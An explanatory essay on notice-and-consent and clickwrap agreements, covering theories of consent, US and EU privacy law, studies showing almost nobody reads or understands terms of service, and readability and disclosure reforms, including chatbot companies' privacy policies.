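# Notice-and-consent and agreement to terms people cannot understand

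## What notice-and-consent is and what consent is supposed to do

Notice-and-consent is the practice of treating a person as having agreed to something because the terms were available and the person then clicked, signed or carried on. Most people encounter it when they install an app, buy a ticket online or join a wireless network. It rests on the old idea that a person's agreement can make it acceptable for others to do things to her or with what is hers. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over whether a click can make those things acceptable when the person knows almost nothing about the terms.

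Suppose a woman opens an account with a company that stores photographs online. She types in her name and email address and presses a button marked "I agree". Beside the button is a link to the terms of service and the privacy policy. She does not open it, and hardly anyone does. Lawyers call an online agreement clickwrap when a person accepts it by clicking a button or ticking a box, usually beside a link to the terms.

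When a customer presses "I agree", she gives the company permission it did not have before to keep her pictures, scan them for faces and tell advertisers what it finds, so far as the terms and local law allow. She also binds herself. She may now owe a monthly fee, and she may well have given up the right to sue in court or to join a class action, since standard consumer contracts often contain such waivers, as the law professor Daniel Solove notes in *Murky Consent* (2024). The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd distinguishes these two effects in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), where she argues that promising creates obligations for oneself and consenting creates rights for others.

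### Consent as a permission

Consent can make a wrongful act permissible, an effect often described with Hurd's phrase "moral magic." People have claims that others stay out of their houses, leave their bodies alone and not read their letters. Anyone who violates such a claim without permission wrongs the person, even if no harm results. Consent lifts the claim, so that entering someone's house is no longer trespass and taking their property is no longer theft. It lifts the claim only for the act in question. A dinner guest who searches the desk upstairs still does wrong, and a company with permission to store photographs does not thereby have permission to sell them.

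How much consent changes morally is less settled. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes eight possible accounts. On six of them, consent cancels a duty that the other party would otherwise have, though it may not do everything needed to make that party's conduct moral. On the other two, consent only stops the person who gave it from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. If a clause allows the company to do something shabby with the woman's photographs, then on these two accounts the company may wrong her even though she has lost her standing to object.

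Scholars also disagree about whether consent is an outward sign or the state of mind behind it. Lawrence Solum's entry on consent in Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, favours the sign. "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone" sounds wrong to him, though it should sound fine if consent were purely mental. He concedes that most jurisdictions nonetheless define legal consent as a mental state. Hurd takes the mental view in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005), a review of Peter Westen's book *The Logic of Consent*. Hurd reasons that if consent gets its power from a person's free choice, and choosing happens in the mind, then consent must happen there too.

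Hurd illustrates this with a Massachusetts case, O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co. (1891). A woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants waiting for smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, not realising she was about to get an injection, and the doctor vaccinated her. Hurd concludes that he violated her rights, because she had never chosen the injection, but that he should be excused, because he had no reasonable grounds to doubt her consent.

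An online company that has recorded a user's click is in a similar position to the doctor, because it has a sign of agreement but may not have the user's actual agreement. Its excuse looks much weaker, though. Solove points out that a website can easily find out whether a visitor opened the privacy notice, and even how long she stayed on the page, but that American law does not require the company to check.

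### When consent counts

Valid consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. Writers on the subject usually hold that consent is valid only if the person is competent and free and has adequate information.

Competence is the capacity to weigh a choice and act on it. People in a delirium lack it, and so do small children, which is why US law on children's data requires a parent's express consent. Adults opening an account usually have this capacity.

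Consent must be free, which first of all rules out duress. Saying "I agree" at knifepoint permits nothing, and Hurd would not even call it consent. Milder pressures are harder to judge. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2019) imagines grandparents who must either accept a social network's privacy policy or stop seeing pictures of their grandchildren. Nobody is threatening them, but many grandparents would still say they had no real option.

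The information condition is the hardest one for notice-and-consent to meet. Hurd and Westen agree that a person must at least understand the nature of the act. A patient who submits to what she believes is a gynaecological examination, for example, has not consented to sex. The woman opening her photo account meets that requirement because she knows she is opening an account, but she does not know what the terms allow the company to do next. Medicine's standard of informed consent is stricter, requiring doctors to disclose relevant facts and patients to understand them. Philosophers dispute whether valid consent needs that kind of understanding.

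### How notice became the main tool of privacy policy

In 1973 a committee of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, concerned about the government's move to computerised records, drew up five principles for handling personal data. As Susser recounts them, no record system could be secret, and people had to be able to find out what their records contained and to correct mistakes. Record-keepers had to make sure that the data were reliable and take precautions against misuse. Only one principle mentioned consent, which it required before anyone could use information collected for one purpose for another. Congress adopted the principles in the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds only federal agencies, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development modelled its 1980 privacy guidelines on them.

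American businesses ended up with a narrower version. In the late 1990s many companies began voluntarily posting privacy notices on their websites, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection regulator, encouraged them. It told Congress in 1998 that a company could give notice by posting a statement of its practices, and that a customer could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen". In 2000 the FTC recommended four principles to business: notice, choice, access and security. Susser observes that these left out the older demands for reliable data and fixed purposes. The remaining requirements were mostly procedural, and a company could do what it wanted with people's information as long as it told them and they went ahead. If it broke its own stated policy, the FTC could pursue it for deceptive trade practice.

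Susser acknowledges why notice-and-consent appealed to so many people. Companies often discover what data are worth only after collecting them, so they disliked having to specify the purpose in advance. Customers differ in how much they care about privacy, and individual choice lets each act on their own preferences. Regulators found it easier to check a company's conduct against its own words than to decide which practices were acceptable. James Nehf, in an abstract that the consumer group Public Citizen posted, treats this last convenience as the main fault, arguing that policy makers who hold to notice and consent avoid deciding which commercial practices they should ban.

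The American approach, known as notice and choice, often doesn't require even a click. A company posts a notice, and the law deems people to consent if they keep dealing with the company or fail to opt out, even if they never visited the page with the notice. Congress wrote this approach into the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers financial institutions, and about a dozen states had adopted similar consumer privacy laws by 2023.

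European law is stricter. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union enacted in 2016, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", given "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". Silence or a box that the company ticked in advance does not count. A company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and a person may withdraw consent to future use of their data.

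The regulation also limits what a company may ask for. Consent is one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data, and another is that a contract with the person requires the processing. The photo company therefore needs no separate consent to store pictures its customer has paid it to store. It would generally need another ground, often consent, to use them for advertising. If it offers the account only to customers who agree to processing that the service does not require, European regulators presume that those customers did not agree freely.

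Solove thinks the European rule is far better than the American one but still inadequate. A ticked box shows very little about what the person knew. Both systems leave individuals to protect themselves, and Solove and Hartzog (2024) find that most privacy laws fit what they call the "Individual Control Model".

### Solove's chain of failures

A decade earlier, Solove (2012) had set out the problem in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, which the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2013. He used the term "privacy self-management" for the arrangement in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to work out the costs and benefits.

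Solove argues that people do not read privacy policies, and that if they do, they do not understand them. If they do understand them, they usually lack the background knowledge to judge what the terms mean for them. Even if they have that knowledge, common biases may still skew their choice, because people respond to how a company frames the options and tend to take a small benefit today over avoiding a larger harm later. Solove compares the person in this position to the man in Franz Kafka's story "Before the Law", who faces a series of doorkeepers, each more powerful than the last.

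Reforms disappoint because people have to open a notice, understand it and then judge its consequences, and fixing one step leaves the next. If a regulator gets people to open the notice, they still face legal prose that is hard to follow. Plainer prose helps with that, but most people still have no way of judging what a data broker might do with a postcode and a date of birth. A notice short enough to be easy also tends to leave out the consequences that would make it worth reading.

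The last link differs from the others, however. Someone who does not know what she has accepted may not have validly consented to it, but on most views someone who understands a poor bargain and takes it anyway has consented, just as a patient may validly choose the worse treatment. Bad decisions by informed people count heavily against a policy that relies on choice to keep people safe. They are much weaker evidence that the consent was invalid, unless the company exploited their poor judgment so far that they were no longer choosing freely.

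Solove adds that even perfectly rational and informed people would struggle, because too many organisations hold their data. He compares them to a student whose five or six teachers each set a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. Yet he does not want to abolish consent, because some people gladly trade their data for a discount or a free service, and a government that forbade this would take away their choice in order to protect it. He calls this the "consent dilemma".

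### Four kinds of ignorance

Solove's chain describes how far the person deciding gets. It is also useful to sort cases by what she does not know and what it would take for her to know it.

Sometimes a user has not read the terms, as is probably true of anyone who has bought a song on iTunes. An interviewee in WTTW's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2014) estimates that the iTunes terms, in very small print, would make a 32-foot scroll. The terms are one click away, but the user lacks the time or inclination to read them.

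Sometimes people read the terms and don't understand them. A privacy policy may allow a company to share data with its "affiliates", a word that the communications scholar Joseph Turow told Pew Research Center nobody outside digital marketing understands. Someone can read such a policy carefully and still not know which companies may receive the data, though a patient expert could tell them.

An expert cannot help when nobody can yet know the consequences. Solove imagines a person who gives away 50,000 pieces of information over ten years without harm. Then she gives away one more, equally innocuous piece, and a newly written algorithm combines it with the others to reveal a fact that damages her. He allows that the algorithm could instead help her, by showing that she is at risk of a deadly disease. The company could not have warned her when she handed over the early pieces, because the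 algorithm did not exist.

Finally, she may be unable to understand the consequences even when all the facts are, in some sense, available. Suppose the photo company's terms allow a large machine-learning model to decide which prices and offers its customers see. Even if the company gave her the whole model, a year to study it and a tutor, she would be unable to work out how it will treat her, so neither more disclosure nor waiting would help. Solove doubts that even experts can fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data.

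## Why almost nobody reads the terms

The woman with the photo account skipped the terms, as nearly everyone does. Surveys are unreliable here because people say they read terms more than they do. Studies that recorded which pages people opened and how long they stayed provide better evidence.

### What shoppers opened

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold or gave away software online. Of those shopping for paid software, one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, the contract that governs how a buyer may use the software.

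Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) had explained the method in a working paper on a smaller sample of 66 companies and 45,091 households. A research company had recruited US households that agreed to install a plug-in, which logged the address of each web page they visited and the time they spent there. The researchers took the logs for January 2007 and found the address of every licence agreement on the sellers' sites. They counted anyone who spent at least one second on such a page as a reader. They wanted cases where reading was possible but optional, so they left out sellers that made customers click "I agree" before paying.

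Many people visit a software company's site only to find a manual or a help forum. The researchers therefore tried several definitions of a shopper, from someone who looked at two pages to someone who started to pay, but the share who looked at the licence hardly changed. On the sites of companies that charged for software, people looked at the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits of two pages or more, and in five of the 5,509 visits in which someone began to pay. The highest rate for paid software, after combining each person's visits over the month, was 0.17%. Even the people who looked at a licence mostly did not read it. In the broadest group they spent a median of 29 seconds on it, while the average licence was 2,277 words long and would take an adult eight to ten minutes to read.

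The logs show that a page was open, but not whether the visitor understood it or cared. The plug-in recorded only web pages, so it would have missed a licence that popped up during installation. It would also have missed a buyer who knew the terms from an earlier version or heard about them from a friend. The researchers were able to check one other source of information, 25 popular sites that carried product reviews or consumer news. In 148,552 shopping sessions, they found only three people who had opened a page about licence terms. The figures also come from a single market in 2007, before most people signed up for things on a phone.

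Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used the same kind of browsing records and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. The people who did read were just as likely to buy when the licence was one-sided as when it was fair. They may not have understood the harsh clauses, or may have expected them never to matter. Since so few shoppers read at all, records like these could miss a modest effect. Still, a law that only requires sellers to display their terms depends on people reading them and acting on what they read, and Marotta-Wurgler found little sign of either.

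### The NameDrop experiments

Browsing records cannot show what people would accept without noticing, so the communication scholars Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and asked people to join it.

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) studied 543 undergraduates signing up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. A quick-join option let them agree to the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% used it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that would take about half an hour to read. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms committed users to "immediately assign their first-born child to NameDrop", and 93% of the students accepted them. The paper reports that 98% missed this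 clause and another about passing data to employers and the US National Security Agency. Students who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted.

The page layout probably contributed. Obar quotes a student who would click "Join" because the terms link was "very small and on the bottom". Other students said that nobody reads terms like these, or that they had skipped them without realising it.

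The second experiment tested whether older people are more careful, as they tend to say they are. For *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch recruited 500 Americans aged 50 and over from a paid survey panel in June 2017 and told them they were reviewing the site before its launch. Of the participants, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and the 112 who opened it spent a median of 24 seconds on it. The terms of service now required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Anyone who could not spare a kidney would have to give a substitute such as a hand, an eyeball or an ear. The terms were accepted by 83.4% of participants. Four people mentioned the organs when the researchers asked about concerns.

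Elsewhere in the same survey, these participants estimated that they had spent more than 16 minutes reading Facebook's privacy policy when they joined. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people say they read such policies.

Researchers who use a fictitious site write the contract themselves, so unlike those who rely on real sales records, they can plant a clause that nobody would knowingly accept and time everyone who passes it. But they cannot easily put anything at stake. The older participants had already signed a university's consent form, and the instructions told them that they could delete their accounts after the review. They moved on to the next part of the survey whether they agreed or not, so they had little reason to study the terms and less reason to worry about losing a kidney. We therefore cannot infer from the 83.4% how many people would sign such a contract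 in earnest.

Only four people wrote about the clause, but some of the other 496 may have noticed it. Eighty-three people rejected the terms, and some of them may have seen the clause but not mentioned it in their open-ended answers. Others may have taken it for a joke.

The experiments do not necessarily understate how much people read in real life. NameDrop offered "Click here to read" as one of two options, directly below "Sign Up!", and 22% of the older adults chose it, more than a hundred times the rate among software shoppers spending their own money. The software firm PC Pitstop ran a similar test on its own customers by putting a clause in its licence that offered a reward to anyone who read that far and got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000 reward.

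Few researchers have measured reading recently. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) still relies on the NameDrop figures and on a small eye-tracking study by Nili Steinfeld from 2016. In the newest experiment, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), Ma, Majumdar and colleagues asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents had to scroll to the end of its privacy policy before they could go on, but Ma and colleagues point out that this does not establish that they read it.

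Length seems to matter. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that when Steinfeld put a 451-word policy directly in front of people, they looked at it for nearly a minute, about half the time needed to read it. By comparison, 24 seconds is a far smaller share of the time needed to read 7,727 words.

### When skipping the terms is rational

It is tempting to call all this laziness, and some of the NameDrop participants did. But an economist would ask what reading is worth. Reading takes time, and it pays only if it might change what the person does. Let q be the chance that reading changes her choice, L the loss she avoids when it does, and c the cost of her time. Then she should read only if

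q × L > c

The chance q is usually small. After reading the terms, she can only accept them or walk away, and rival services may have similar terms. Also, most harsh clauses deal with events that seldom happen, such as a lawsuit.

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimates that a typical policy takes ten minutes to read and values an hour of leisure at $4.48, so reading one policy at home costs about 75 cents. If one policy in 1,000 contains something that would make the user walk away, reading is worthwhile only if walking away saves her about $750 or more. If the chance is one in 100, the figure is $75. For a free photo account, savings of either size seem unlikely to most people, although a leaked or misused archive of family pictures could well cost more than that.

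People do respond to these incentives a little. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licence when the software was free, perhaps because they suspected a catch, or when the company had low revenue. These effects were small compared with the general tendency not to open it.

Ma and colleagues offer some evidence on whether reading the terms would change people's decisions. Parents viewed an app's policy and then took a six-question quiz on it. In three of the study's six versions, those who did badly saw the correct answers and could then consent anyway, and 97.3% of them did. Learning what the policy contained rarely changed their decision. But the app was hypothetical, and most parents may have found its terms ordinary.

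It is hard to call not reading the terms rational, because a user who hasn't read them doesn't know how bad they are and so can't tell whether they are worth reading. She can only guess from the company's reputation and from the fact that nothing terrible has happened so far. This works tolerably well as long as most terms are harmless, but it also benefits companies whose terms are unusually bad.

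Few people seem to calculate whether reading the terms is worth their time. The older NameDrop participants said that they were in a hurry, that policies were boring and that skipping them was a habit. That habit is probably sensible for most online accounts, even if nobody reasoned their way into it. Philosophers dispute the separate question of whether choosing not to read is a valid exercise of a right.

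### The cost of reading everything

Even if each policy were worth ten minutes, nobody could keep it up. McDonald and Cranor estimated the yearly total for the United States by multiplying three numbers:

T = P × R × n

"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" puts P, the number of Americans online, at 221 million. R, the time to read one policy, is about ten minutes, which is the median length of the policies on 75 popular websites (2,514 words) divided by a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Nobody had measured n, the number of different sites a person visits in a year. The paper estimates it at 1,462 by multiplying monthly counts from the ratings company Nielsen by twelve and scaling the result down because people return to the same sites.

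"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" estimates that a person would need 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day, to read the policy of every site they visit, assuming ten minutes per policy and 1,462 sites. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its table and inputs give 244.) The total for the whole country is about 54 billion hours a year. Using shorter and longer policies and different site counts gives a range of 181 to 304 hours per person. Skimming each policy for the answer to one simple question would still take 154 hours.

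McDonald and Cranor also valued this time at $3,534 per person and $781 billion for the country, when American companies spent about $21 billion a year on online advertising. These figures are much less certain than their estimate of the hours because they depend on valuing time at home at a quarter of the average wage and time at work at twice the wage. Fewer than a third of the policies in the estimate are read at work, but they account for almost four-fifths of the cost. The total would be much lower if a minute of reading at work cost an employer less than twice the wage.

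People do not actually spend the estimated 244 hours a year reading privacy policies. Cranor, who studies these policies for a living, told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that even she does not.

*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) collected more than 50,000 policies from 1996 to 2021 and found that their average length had roughly doubled in ten years. By 2021 the average policy took 17 minutes to read, which brings the yearly total to more than 400 hours. That total keeps the earlier figure of 1,462 sites a year, so it reflects longer policies but not changes in people's browsing. Policies grew especially when new privacy laws took effect, including the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act, so laws meant to inform people about their data also gave them more to read.

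*An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) gives a lower estimate, an average of 5.6 minutes per policy across 207,000 sites. The difference arises largely because Wagner's sample leans towards popular sites, which have longer policies. But a single site often passes data to other companies with policies of their own, and reading the site's policy and all of theirs takes 84.7 minutes per site. Doing that for 1,462 sites would take over 2,000 hours a year, about as much time as a full-time job. That total is too high, because the same companies appear on many sites and she would need to read each policy only once. Even so, the policy she sees on the site is often only a small part of what she would need to read.

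### Whether a few readers can protect everyone else

Even if hardly anyone reads the terms, sellers may not be free to write whatever they like. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a seller may have to treat all its customers fairly to keep the few who check. Shoppers who compare prices protect other customers in a similar way, because a shop that raises its prices to exploit careless customers also loses the careful ones. Bakos and colleagues call this the "informed minority" hypothesis. The idea has also mattered in court. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a software licence partly on the ground that competition among sellers protects consumers.

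Whether it works depends on how many readers there are, and a simple model shows how many it takes. Suppose a seller makes a margin of m dollars on each sale with fair terms. A harsh clause would save it another s dollars per sale. A share f of buyers reads the terms and refuses to buy if the clause is there, while everyone else buys regardless. With fair terms the seller earns m per potential customer. With the harsh clause it earns (1 − f)(m + s), because it makes more on each sale but loses the readers. Fair terms are at least as profitable when

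m ≥ (1 − f)(m + s)

which rearranges to

f ≥ s / (m + s)

If a seller makes $10 on each sale, fair terms earn it $10,000 from 1,000 customers. Now suppose two of those customers read the terms and refuse to buy if they find an unfair clause. A clause worth 2 cents a sale earns the seller 998 × $10.02, or $9,999.96, so it is very slightly better off without the clause. A clause worth 3 cents earns $10,009.94, so the seller includes it. The two readers can therefore deter only clauses worth about 2 cents or less. To deter a clause worth a dollar, about 91 customers in 1,000 would have to read the terms and refuse to buy.

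Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation with real prices. Their example of a term that buyers like but that costs the seller money was technical support, which they estimated at about 20% of the product's price. On their assumptions, about a fifth of shoppers would have to read the licence to make sellers offer it, some 200 times the share they observed. In Schwartz and Wilde's illustration, 20% to 30% of buyers had to be informed.

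The model makes three assumptions that favour the theory. It assumes that every reader understands the clause and refuses it, but the readers in Marotta-Wurgler's study bought just as often when the licence was one-sided. If that is typical, f is close to zero however many people read. It also assumes that the seller cannot tell readers from everyone else. But a website can see who opened the terms, and a company can keep a harsh contract for everyone while quietly making exceptions for customers who complain. Finally, it assumes that readers want what other customers want, which may not be true. Someone who reads a software licence may care a great deal about the right to copy the program, and the seller could grant that right while keeping a clause that hurts everyone else.

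Getting more people to read the terms is also hard because each reader spends ten minutes of her own time, while any improvement goes to all customers. So even those who would benefit if more people read the terms have good reason to leave the reading to others.

Other assumptions make things look worse than they are. The model leaves out courts and regulators, and in it, customers who did not read the terms never find out what the seller did to them. In practice they sometimes do, and they tell other people. In February 2009 a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms in a way that hurt users. Because major news outlets picked up the story, it took very few readers to get Facebook to change the terms again.

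In earlier work on 647 software licences, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all were harsher than the rules that would apply without a contract, but not all were as harsh as the law allowed. Bakos and colleagues therefore do not claim that unread terms must be bad, and they suggest that sellers may hold back to protect their reputations. This explanation is more plausible for Facebook than for the hundreds of small software companies whose licences newspapers would not cover.

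## Why readers do not understand the terms

Suppose the woman with the photo account is one of the few people who open the terms, and she reads them to the end. How much she learns depends on how the company wrote them and on what she already knew, both of which researchers have measured.

### How hard the terms are to read

Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, scored the readability of the sign-in-wrap contracts, which people accept by signing up for a site, of the 500 most popular American websites that use them, including Google, Facebook and Amazon. They wanted to know whether an ordinary customer could read these contracts, because American courts routinely hold customers to them whether or not they have read them.

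They used two standard formulas, both of which need only the average number of words in a sentence (W) and the average number of syllables in a word (S):

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × W − 84.6 × S

grade level = 0.39 × W + 11.8 × S − 15.59

Reading ease runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means an easier text. Grade level estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. If a contract averages 27 words a sentence and 1.7 syllables a word, its reading ease is about 36 and its grade level is 15, so a reader would need about three years of college. Experts usually recommend that texts for the public have a reading ease of at least 60 and a grade level of 8 or lower, because most American adults read at about an eighth-grade level.

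The median contract scored 34.2 for reading ease, about the same as an academic journal article, and 14.9 for grade level. On each measure, only two of the 500 contracts met the recommendation. In 70.4% of them the average sentence was longer than 25 words, and one game company's contract had a 161-word sentence. *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts* applied the same formulas to the terms of the largest American retailers, software companies, banks and credit card companies, and found that they were also written for college readers.

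A good readability score does not guarantee a clear text, because the formulas measure only the length of words and sentences. The sentence "We may share data with our partners to help improve our service" has a reading ease of about 82, and a fifth-grader could read it. But no reader could tell from it who the partners are, which data they get or what counts as an improvement.

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, tried to measure this kind of vagueness. They collected 74 versions of the privacy policies of companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They then counted the sentences with at least one word from a published list of vague words, such as "might" or "sometimes". The share of these sentences fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, compared with 72% for ordinary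 software and websites in 2021. But the average number of vague words in a policy rose from about 200 to about 300, because the policies got longer.

The AI companies' policies averaged 3,346 words, while ordinary policies averaged 2,178 in 2019. The AI companies' policies had a median reading grade level of 15.7 in 2025, compared with 11.9 for ordinary policies in 2000 and 13.2 in 2019. Ordinary policies have also grown longer since 2019, so these figures do not prove that AI companies now write worse policies than everyone else. A word like "might" may also be honest when a company does not know what it will do. Tao and colleagues noticed that adding technical detail to make a policy less vague can make it harder to read.

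### What readers get wrong

In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues tested whether different people got the same meaning from the same text. They gave policies from shopping, news and entertainment companies to privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers, who stood in for typical internet users. Everyone answered nine questions about what data each company collected, how it used the data and how long it kept them.

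All three groups understood some statements about collecting and deleting data in the same way. They disagreed most about whether and how a company shared data with others, which is often what a worried customer most wants to know. The experts disagreed with the other two groups and with one another. Poor reading by ordinary people would not explain why the experts disagreed among themselves, which suggests that some of the policies had no clear meaning. In that case, more patience or a better education would not have helped the customer much.

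People also bring mistaken beliefs to what they read. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that the research organisation NORC conducted in the late summer of 2022. A nationally representative sample of 2,014 American adults judged 17 statements true or false, or answered that they didn't know. The researchers gave an F for nine or fewer correct answers. 77% of respondents got an F, and one person got an A.

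Only 44% of respondents knew that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without their permission, and a third believed that having a policy prohibits this. People with that belief misunderstand the policy before they open it and have less reason to read it. Only 18% knew that the main American health privacy law does not stop health apps from selling their users' data to marketers.

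The grading was strict. Someone who tossed a coin for all 17 statements would have about a 31% chance of avoiding an F. A smaller share of respondents avoided one, probably because so many admitted that they didn't know the answers. Some statements, such as one about cities that have banned the police from using facial recognition, also matter little to anyone deciding whether to open an account. Still, the low scores fit people's own view of their knowledge, as 60% agreed that they did not understand how digital marketers learn about them.

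Turow and colleagues conclude that "informed consent at scale is a myth". Their survey is good evidence that people lack the background knowledge to judge a privacy policy, but weaker evidence that nobody could tell them what they need to know when they need it. For example, a fertility app could state in one line that it sells data to marketers and that health privacy law does not prevent this. The case against consent therefore depends partly on whether better notices would work.

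### Finding out whether a chatbot learns from its users

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages, so many would want to know whether the company uses the conversations to train its models. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, tried to find out for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They followed the links from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, then opened an account with each chatbot and gathered the documents it linked to.

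The researchers ended up with 28 documents, including six from OpenAI (its main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages). The extra documents nearly always described practices that the main policy left out. The researchers read and coded everything by hand, and a second team member checked each person's work.

A study of six chatbot companies' policies concluded that all six appear to train on customers' chats by default. For Amazon, the study relied on a notice inside the chatbot, because the company's written policies did not mention AI training. It was unclear whether Meta offered a way to opt out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 but did not say whether they trained on teenagers' conversations. None of the six gave details of how it stored chats or made clear when it separated them from the user's identity.

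Even the paper is inconsistent on some of these points. Its text lists Google and Meta as giving users no clear way to opt out, but its table shows one for Google. The text also includes Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that may train on uploaded files, while the table marks both as "Not Specified". These may be editing slips. But if privacy researchers with all the documents can reach two different answers, an ordinary user is unlikely to find the right one.

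All of these companies also revise their policies often, so the details from May 2025 are a poor guide to what they do now. Before the paper came out, for example, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats unless the customer opted out, instead of asking for permission first. King and colleagues note that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the other documents.

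### The transparency paradox

King and colleagues describe privacy policies as "too much—but also not enough". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had earlier called this problem the transparency paradox. A notice that covers everything a company does with people's data is too much for them to take in, while one short enough to take in leaves out the details that would have mattered to them.

The rules that King and colleagues found for keeping conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini show how readers can fail to understand terms. Google kept conversations for 18 months by default, but customers could change this to three or 36 months. If a human reviewer had looked at a conversation, Google disconnected it from the customer's account and kept it for three years by default. Customers could also start a temporary chat, which Google kept for three days.

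If Google shortened all this to "We keep your chats for 18 months, and you can change that," anyone could understand it, but it would be false for every conversation that a reviewer had read. It would also mislead the people who cared most. Someone who asked about a frightening diagnosis and then chose to keep chats for only three months would not learn that a copy might be kept for three years.

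If Google added a sentence about reviewers to its short notice, readers would want to know how many chats the reviewers see, whether the text itself could identify its writer, and whether the company trains on it. Answering these questions, and the ones that followed, would make the notice as long as the policy it replaced.

The paradox applies only when a company does complicated things with data. King and colleagues mention Proton, which keeps no record of what people type to its chatbot or of the chatbot's replies. Proton can tell its customers this in a sentence without leaving out much that matters. A law that limited what companies may do with data would therefore also make their notices shorter.

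Some companies try to avoid the paradox by putting a short version beside the full one. About 5% of the websites in Benoliel and Becher's sample did so. Tumblr, a blogging site, had a dense clause about who could use its service, and beneath it a friendly box telling readers that they had to be the "Minimum Age". The box did not give the age, so readers had to go back to the clause to learn that it was 13, or usually 16 in the European Union. Benoliel and Becher also ask which text would bind the customer in a dispute.

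### Simpler notices, labels and warnings

Benoliel and Becher want the law to require companies to write contracts that score at least 60 for reading ease and no higher than eighth grade for reading level. If a company failed, a court would no longer treat its customers as having read the contract, and could replace an unreadable term with one very unfavorable to the company. The rule would be easy to enforce because Microsoft Word calculates both scores. But a company could pass the test with sentences like the one about sharing data with partners, so the rule might well produce contracts that were easier to read but no more informative.

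Privacy labels are inspired by the nutrition panels on food. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a one-page version in 2009, and Apple and Google later required app developers to describe their data practices in a standard format. Turow and colleagues think these labels do not work. Their main evidence is that the *Washington Post* checked some of Apple's labels in January 2021 and found them inaccurate. It is serious that some developers filled in the labels wrongly, but this does not show that people would misunderstand an accurate one.

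The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton (2016) tested simplification more directly. In an experiment with a sample of Americans, they compared an ordinary privacy notice with versions that followed the usual advice on clear design or used a warning label. The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected or how much personal information they were willing to share. The experiment was a survey, and people might pay more attention to a notice from a company they dealt with. They might also pay less, since a researcher would rarely question them about it afterwards.

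Ayres and Schwartz (2013), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, propose giving up on getting people to read the whole contract. Instead, a company would regularly survey its customers to find out what they believed the terms to be. Courts would enforce any term at least as good as the median customer expected, even if the company had buried it. The company could enforce a worse term only by putting it in a warning box with a standard border designed by the government. To keep trivia out of the box, the law would make companies leave out terms that customers already expected and list the rest in order of importance to customers.

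Facebook users who were surveyed correctly guessed many of the terms they hadn't read, but a few terms were worse than they had expected. If this is typical, a customer would need to learn only a handful of facts, which seems far more realistic than reading thousands of words. Terms about training on chats would be good candidates for a box listing those facts. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training, and many were mistaken about what opting out or asking for deletion would do.

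The proposal's weak point is that it relies on people expecting decent treatment. In Turow and colleagues' survey, 74% of Americans wanted control over what marketers learn about them but believed they had little. If customers come to expect the worst, a company can treat them that way without a warning. The median is also a rough standard, since nearly half the customers might have expected something better than the term they got.

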